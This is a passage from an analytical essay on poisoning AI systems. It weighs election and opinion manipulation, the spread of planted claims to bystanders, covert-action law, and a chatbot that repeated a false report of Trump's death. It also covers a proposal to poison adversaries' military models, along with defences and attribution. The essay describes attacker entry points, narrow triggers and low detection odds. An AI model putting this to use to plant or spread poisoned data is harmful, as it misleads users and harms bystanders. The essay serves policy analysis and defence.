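Some attackers may not care who is affected. A company that sells a useless supplement can profit from any customer. It doesn't need to see the query distribution, because orders show whether the planted recommendations are working. Diffuse influence suits this goal well, and the companies that flooded r/biohackers with promotional posts evidently thought so.

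People often extend the argument to politics. A few thousand votes can decide an election, and every vote counts the same, so an operation that shifts a small share of a large electorate might determine the winner without targeting any particular voter. Suppose altered answers reach 1% of voters and raise a candidate's support among them by 20 percentage points. The candidate's overall support then rises by 0.2 points. If all of that gain comes from the only opponent, the gap between the two changes by 0.4 points.

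Whether that shift changes the winner depends on the final margin, which nobody knows in advance. If polls show a tie and the final margin typically differs from them by 3 points (one standard deviation), a shift of 0.4 points changes the winner about 5 percent of the time. The assumed effect of 20 points is also generous, since it is roughly what an open conversation achieved in experiments. If altered answers raise support by only 1 point instead of 20, the chance of changing the winner falls to about 0.3 percent.

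So even in a close election, the attacker needs some targeting. The altered answers must reach people who can vote in it, favour the same candidate and arrive before the vote. In a small country with its own language, the attacker can reach mostly eligible voters by altering only answers in that language. In a presidential election that one American state decides, choosing a language helps very little. If the state has 3 percent of the country's population, roughly 97 percent of the altered answers go to people whose votes won't affect the result, unless the planted story mainly interests the state's own voters. The deadline is also a problem, because a filter change in the last week could undo the whole operation.

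An attacker with patience and money could try to influence many elections. With a 5 percent chance of changing the winner in each, twenty tied elections would produce one changed winner on average, though the attacker couldn't predict which. But if all twenty attempts depend on the same few chatbots, a single update could make them all fail, so the actual number of changed winners might well be zero.

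An operation might try to slowly change what people take for granted, such as getting them to assume that a certain border has always been disputed. It has no deadline and no particular voters to reach, but it needs broad, repeated exposure over years and an effect that lasts. If a campaign adds 0.1 points to support for a view each month, and 40 percent of the existing effect survives each month (about what Hackenburg and colleagues measured after one month), the total levels off at about 0.17 points (0.1 ÷ 0.6). If nothing faded, it would reach 1.2 points in a year.

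This calculation assumes that effects keep fading at the same rate, which nobody has shown. Beliefs that survive the first month may last much longer, and people may repeat a claim to each other after they have forgotten where they read it. But it is also an assumption that tiny effects must eventually add up to a large one. Beliefs that most people take for granted tend to concern well-covered subjects, where planted text has the most competition. A government that controls much of what is published in a language can overcome that competition far more easily than a network of websites that hardly anyone visits. Because public opinion moves for many other reasons over ten years, the attacker would probably never find out whether the campaign had worked.

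General distrust, where people stop relying on any source, seems to require the least from an attacker, because readers don't need to believe anything in particular. A confused answer, like many in He's test on building regulations, may be enough, so many attacks that fail to persuade would still count as successes.

However, people have to notice that something is wrong before they lose trust, and in the experiment by Jones and colleagues they mostly didn't unless somebody showed them the correct answers. Hidden poisoning therefore creates little distrust, while poisoning that is discovered makes readers give less weight to the next planted answer. An attacker can hope to persuade some readers and make others distrustful, but can't do both to the same reader at the same time. News coverage of an operation, which journalists control, may also spread more distrust than the operation itself.

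## Consequences of an audience the attacker did not choose

People who poison a public AI system can't keep the altered answers away from their fellow citizens, people uninvolved in the dispute, or researchers looking for tampering. Intelligence agencies had a similar problem long before chatbots, because newspapers at home could pick up a false story planted abroad.

### Propaganda that came home

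In 1976, a U.S. Senate inquiry known as the Church Committee described how material the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) supported abroad had also reached Americans. The CIA had produced, subsidised or sponsored well over a thousand books by the end of 1967, about a quarter of them in English. That year, after publicity about several organisations the agency secretly funded, its head of covert operations, Desmond FitzGerald, banned it from publishing in the United States. But he accepted that Americans would still come across such material from abroad, and called this fallout "inevitable and consequently permissible."

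CIA propaganda planted abroad also reached American readers. During a propaganda effort over Chile's 1970 election, a CIA cable summary noted that the agency's themes were still circulating in seven Latin American cities, and that the New York Times and the Washington Post had also carried items. More than 30 American newspapers subscribed to a European news service that the CIA secretly controlled. A former senior official testified that British spies in the nineteenth century could plant a story in a local paper and be fairly confident that nobody elsewhere would hear of it, but that this was no longer possible. A chatbot can spread a planted story without an editor reprinting it, since anyone who asks a matching question may get it.

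The committee thought fallout was probably most serious when the public depended on the contaminated source, for example after events in remote places that few news organisations could cover. Data voids pose much the same problem. The committee also worried about specialists, such as scholars of China in the 1960s, who had little else to read. Some CIA-backed books on China circulated mainly in the United States before the agency distributed them abroad, and a writer under contract to the CIA reviewed one of the agency's books in the New York Times. E. Howard Hunt, who had managed the agency's contacts with publishers, doubted that many of the CIA books from one American publisher had reached foreign readers.

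Lawmakers were affected too. In 1974 and 1975, the CIA gave $170,000 a year to the publications of a Vietnamese institution it had helped create. According to its records, the CIA didn't intend to direct propaganda at the United States, but the embassy in Washington sent the institution's magazine to every member of Congress.

The CIA tried to protect senior officials from its own "black propaganda", which appears to come from an unfriendly source. Its staff had to alert other intelligence offices if an operation might influence those officials or the government's intelligence estimates, but nobody had to warn Congress or the public. An agency that poisoned a chatbot could circulate a similar warning listing the claims it had planted, but it couldn't list the altered answers, which might mix those claims with genuine information and cite no source. Warnings also reveal the operation to more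 people. To limit fallout from its two European news services, the CIA had to tell a senior official at the major American dailies that it controlled the services.

A government that plants a false story in a chatbot's answers loses little if its own citizens read it there, as long as it already tells them the same story. But any government has a problem if its own analysts start to rely on claims it made up.

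### What American law forbids

Since 1991, the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* has barred covert action "intended to influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media." Covert action means government activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the government's role. The president must approve each action in writing and report it to Congress's intelligence committees.

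As worded, the ban depends on what an operation is intended to do, so it doesn't cover one aimed at foreign opinion merely because Americans also see the results, even if the planners expected them to. FitzGerald took a similar position in 1967.

Suppose an American operation alters 50,000 English-language answers about a foreign government, and Americans receive 20,000 of them. The planners could say that they meant to influence the foreigners who received the other 30,000, and that the effect on Americans was incidental. A congressional committee might not believe them, but the law sets no limit on how many Americans an operation may affect. The law also applies only to the US government, so it doesn't protect Americans from a foreign government or a company.

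### A president who had not died

In June 2026, people who asked the search engine DuckDuckGo whether Donald Trump was dead got an AI summary with the false claim that he had died of rabies on 7 June. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) traces the claim to r/poisonai, a Reddit forum that began in January and had 46,000 followers by August. According to one post, Vice President JD Vance, also supposedly dead, was 205 years old and had infected Trump by biting him.

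Nobody reading that post would take it for news. But Dellinger (2026) reports in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* that DuckDuckGo's AI results presented the story as fact, including the claim that Vance had given Trump rabies and died of it too. Reddit took no action against the forum because, its spokesperson said, "it is clearly satire." That judgment was reasonable for Reddit's own users, but it didn't help people who saw only the search result.

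Dellinger blames the error partly on the activists' campaign and partly on the AI's poor handling of several sources. DuckDuckGo was an odd victim for opponents of AI because it had been attracting people who wanted to avoid AI in their search results. Its AI tool ran on models from Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI, but most of the embarrassment fell on DuckDuckGo rather than on those companies.

Sources describe the activists' goals differently. Schurter (2026), in *Suchmaschinen-KI behauptet, Trump sei an Tollwut gestorben*, reports that the Reddit users wanted to draw attention to problems with AI. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (2026) describes a wider movement that wants to make future models less useful. The article also warns of collateral damage.

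An absurd error about a famous person suits the first goal because anyone can check it and journalists enjoy reporting it, but by August the error appeared to be gone. The second goal needs errors that developers don't notice, and users probably won't notice them either. If a model learns from the faulty code that Poison Fountain serves to crawlers, a programmer who has never heard of the dispute may end up using faulty code. The material might also harm university labs and small companies that rely on ready-made datasets more than large developers that can afford their own filtering, though nobody has measured this.

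### Speed, intensity and control

Covert operations of many kinds have disappointed the people who ordered them. The security researcher Lennart Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), offers a general explanation. He defines subversion as secretly exploiting weaknesses in a system of rules and practices to harm an adversary. The system can be an institution or a computer network. Because somebody else designed and runs it, the operators must find a weakness, use it without detection, gain enough control and keep that control until the system produces the effect they want. This work limits three things:

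- speed, the time from the start of an operation to its effects
- intensity, which combines how severe the effects are for each target with how many targets there are
- control over the system and over the effects

Improving one tends to worsen the other two, and Maschmeyer argues that an operation can maximise two at most.

Maschmeyer illustrates this with two Russian cyberattacks from 2017. The hackers took about six months to prepare NotPetya, a destructive program they hid in updates to Ukrainian accounting software. It disabled an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine and reduced the country's economic output that year by about 0.5 percent. It also spread to organisations in 65 countries, including Rosneft, Russia's state-owned oil company. The hackers spent twelve months on its successor, BadRabbit, which didn't spread automatically. Some victims clicked on a fake software update,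 while the hackers had apparently already broken into the networks of their infrastructure targets in Ukraine. BadRabbit reached about 200 targets and achieved nothing of strategic value, and 65 percent of the victims were in Russia. Maschmeyer cites evidence that the fake update was a decoy, but the attack still shows that an attacker can control how a program spreads without being able to choose whom it harms.

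Poisoning broadly fits his definition, because the attacker works through a system that others built. A page on the public web can alter answers for any number of people within a day, but the attacker has little control over who they are. A document planted in one organisation's files gives the attacker more control but takes longer and affects fewer people.

Maschmeyer's claim about secrecy, that discovery typically means failure, fits poisoning less well. The Pravda network was still publishing two years after VIGINUM exposed it, and r/poisonai organises in public. When somebody discovers an altered answer, the developer can correct it, but the people who planted the text can plant more. The trilemma also describes the best that operators can achieve, and many poisoning attempts fall far short of it. For example, articles that enter a model's training data years after publication, and then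 change nothing, are slow, weak and uncontrolled.

In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, Healey (2022) accepts that the trade-offs are real but doubts they are specific to subversion, since bomber commanders in the Second World War faced them too. He would add secrecy as a fourth variable, because some operations need much more of it than others. He also thinks studying attacks one at a time misses their cumulative effect and underrates "one-to-multitude" attacks. In the SolarWinds intrusion, for example, Russian hackers gained access to 18,000 organisations at once and then exploited more than a hundred of them.

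Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, argues that the owner of a bomb controls it and can calculate its destructive power, whereas subversion depends on a system that belongs to someone else. He treats secrecy as a precondition for subversion rather than a variable. He also argues that a larger scale increases the risk of losing control, and that a large effect isn't necessarily useful.

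On poisoning, Maschmeyer is more convincing about control and Healey about secrecy. The SolarWinds hackers could see which organisations they had reached and pick the ones they wanted, which turned a very broad attack into a targeted one. Someone who plants articles on the web can't do this, because they get no list of the people who received altered answers.

### Poisoning an enemy's military AI

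A military system with a limited set of users looks like a better target for an attacker who wants to avoid bystanders. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) proposes that the United States secretly poison the AI systems of adversaries' armed forces so that, for instance, enemy drones might fail to recognise American vehicles. The institute is part of the US Military Academy at West Point, but Major Aaron Conti, the Army lawyer who wrote the article, was expressing personal views.

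Conti would treat this as covert action that the president must approve. The law of armed conflict applies only during armed conflict, but the article recommends following three of its principles beforehand as a matter of policy. Distinction means targeting only systems that serve military purposes. Proportionality rules out attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Necessity requires a concrete military advantage.

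Whether an attacker could confine the effects to lawful targets depends first on where the poison enters. The article describes using a compromised engineer on the adversary's side as the most effective method, but also the hardest and riskiest. Such an engineer could alter only one military system. But the article also lists academic pipelines and repositories of training data as possible entry points, and civilian systems may learn from the same data. An attacker who used those to target a military system could also affect civilian ones.

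Even if only the military system changes, its mistakes can kill civilians. Suppose a drone's software classifies 1,000 civilian lorries and 10 American military vehicles. Before the poisoning, it recognises all the military vehicles and mistakes one lorry for a military vehicle. The poisoning makes the two types harder to tell apart, so the software now misses five of the military vehicles and mistakes ten lorries for them. The attack protects five military vehicles and puts nine more lorries at risk. A trigger that worked only on American vehicles could avoid this, and the article recommends limiting the effect to clearly defined military situations.

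The attacker would have trouble checking that the limit worked. Outsiders can't test a closed military system the way they can test a public chatbot, so they would have to judge proportionality from an estimate of civilian harm that they couldn't verify. An insider might run some tests but would risk discovery.

The Lieber Institute article also acknowledges that an adversary might keep using a damaged system, blame the United States for civilians the system killed, or poison American systems in return. Conti considers the United States particularly vulnerable to retaliation because its military systems rely partly on open, commercial and foreign data. The article acknowledges that poisoning could reduce trust in AI worldwide, but argues that national security justifies it.

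### When the same model serves everyone

Hershkovitz treats the spread that Conti wants to limit as the attacker's main strength. If attackers poison a widely used dataset, model or software library, thousands of systems built on it could inherit the problem. A single poisoned language model might misclassify visa applications in one government department and emergency alerts in another. Defence and intelligence agencies often train public models further on their own data, so Hershkovitz argues that a poisoned model could enter classified work without anyone breaking into a classified network.

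Conti and Hershkovitz disagree less than this suggests, because they mostly write about different systems. Conti wants to poison a chosen military system, while Hershkovitz warns about resources that everyone shares. A government that followed Conti's principles could hardly poison a public chatbot, since it couldn't restrict the altered answers to soldiers.

The main disagreement is about how separate military systems are from public models. If Hershkovitz is right that military systems often build on public models, an attacker may not need an insider. But the same poisoned model could also affect hospitals, banks and the attacker's own armed forces. This wide spread helps attackers who don't care who gets hurt and gives others a reason not to attack.

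Hershkovitz's main cases are a Microsoft chatbot that users corrupted in 2016, manipulations of Wikipedia and an image dataset, the Pravda network, and a study of a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin. None of them shows an attack reaching an intelligence agency this way. An agency's own fine-tuning might also weaken the effect of poisoning, as ordinary post-training did in some experiments, though some triggers still worked afterward. The danger is plausible, but nobody has shown how large it is.

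### What outsiders can check

An attacker who affects a large public audience also gives investigators many chances to notice. Journalists, rival governments and the victims of a smear can ask a model the same question repeatedly, as the attacker can, without the developer's permission. Researchers can also compare answers in different languages, as the NATO centre in Riga did for Latvia's election. But investigators need to know which topics to check and have some way to recognise a false answer.

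Outside testing doesn't work if the attack affects only a few users. Suppose someone has planted a false preference in the AI assistants of 5 of an organisation's 2,000 employees. An outsider who questions the public version will see ordinary answers, however often they ask. If the organisation's security staff inspect the assistants of 100 employees chosen at random, the chance that they include at least one of the five is about 23 percent:

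1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23

They would have to inspect about 900 for a 95 percent chance. They would also have to recognise the false preference, which is difficult if it looks like something the employee might have saved.

Attackers who narrow the audience hide the attack from the public, but they may leave evidence, such as an emailed link or a planted file, in the target organisation's records. The organisation can search those records and has a strong reason to investigate.

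### What the defences cost

No single check covers both kinds of attack. The table compares the main options.

| Defence | What it can catch | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling a public system's answers | Broad changes on topics the testers think of | Staff time, and new tests after every update | Changes limited to a few users |
| Blocking or moderating sources | Text from known sites and accounts | Loss of genuine material | Copies on other sites |
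| Auditing a model before using it | Some planted behaviours | Expensive specialist work | Small distortions and dormant triggers |
| Recording where data came from | Data from unknown or altered sources | Record-keeping from the start, and less usable data | False text from an approved source |
| Inspecting an organisation's files and assistants | Changes that affect only its own users | Staff time and employees' privacy | Planted material that looks genuine |

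Of these, sampling takes the fewest resources for anyone outside the company that runs the system, but it only finds problems, which somebody else then has to fix. Moderation works on a much larger scale and is never finished. Reddit told AdNews that recent improvements were blocking 23 million views of spam a day and had caught around 25,000 fake posts and comments, but had reduced users' exposure to spam by only 20 percent. A stricter policy would remove more false text, but also more jokes and honest mistakes.

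Hershkovitz concludes that attackers can often cause trouble with few resources, while defenders need many to find, check and repair it. This is probably true of a single planted page but less clear for a whole campaign, since most planted text changes nothing and defenders can leave it in place. The memorandum advises agencies to assume that some poisoning will happen and to plan for decisions with unreliable AI. This takes time, and an attacker can force agencies to spend some of that time without poisoning anything. Hershkovitz notes that suspicion of poisoning alone can lead officials to slow down, overrule their systems or abandon them.

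### Why it is hard to identify the attacker

Investigators who find an altered answer may still not know who caused it. If the chatbot cites a page, they can look up who runs the site, but the site may have copied the claim from elsewhere. An answer based on training data may cite nothing. Investigators also can't see the intention in the text. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that what the poisoning groups do is functionally similar to what brands do when they try to get into AI answers.

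Often there is also an innocent explanation. Suppose a chatbot's answers about the war in Ukraine become more favourable to Russia, and investigators suspect a particular network. They think a shift like this had a 60 percent chance of happening if the network planted material, and a 40 percent chance if it didn't, because search rankings change and independent news sites block crawlers. If they had considered the network's involvement as likely as not, the shift should raise their estimate only to 60 percent:

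0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.6

Few governments would impose sanctions on that basis. Better evidence usually comes from outside the AI system. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes a fake American think tank whose website published a hundred reports, totaling more than half a million words, in nine days. The reports were meant to prime chatbots with pro-Israel arguments. Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher at the Quincy Institute in Washington, reported that an advertising firm created the site and that the Israeli government paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts.

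Investigators can use payments like these to identify who was behind a website, but not to show that the website changed any chatbot's answers. For that, they would have to compare answers with and without its pages, which outsiders can rarely do on a commercial system. Even though the r/poisonai campaign posted in public view, it is still uncertain how much its posts contributed to the false report of Trump's death.
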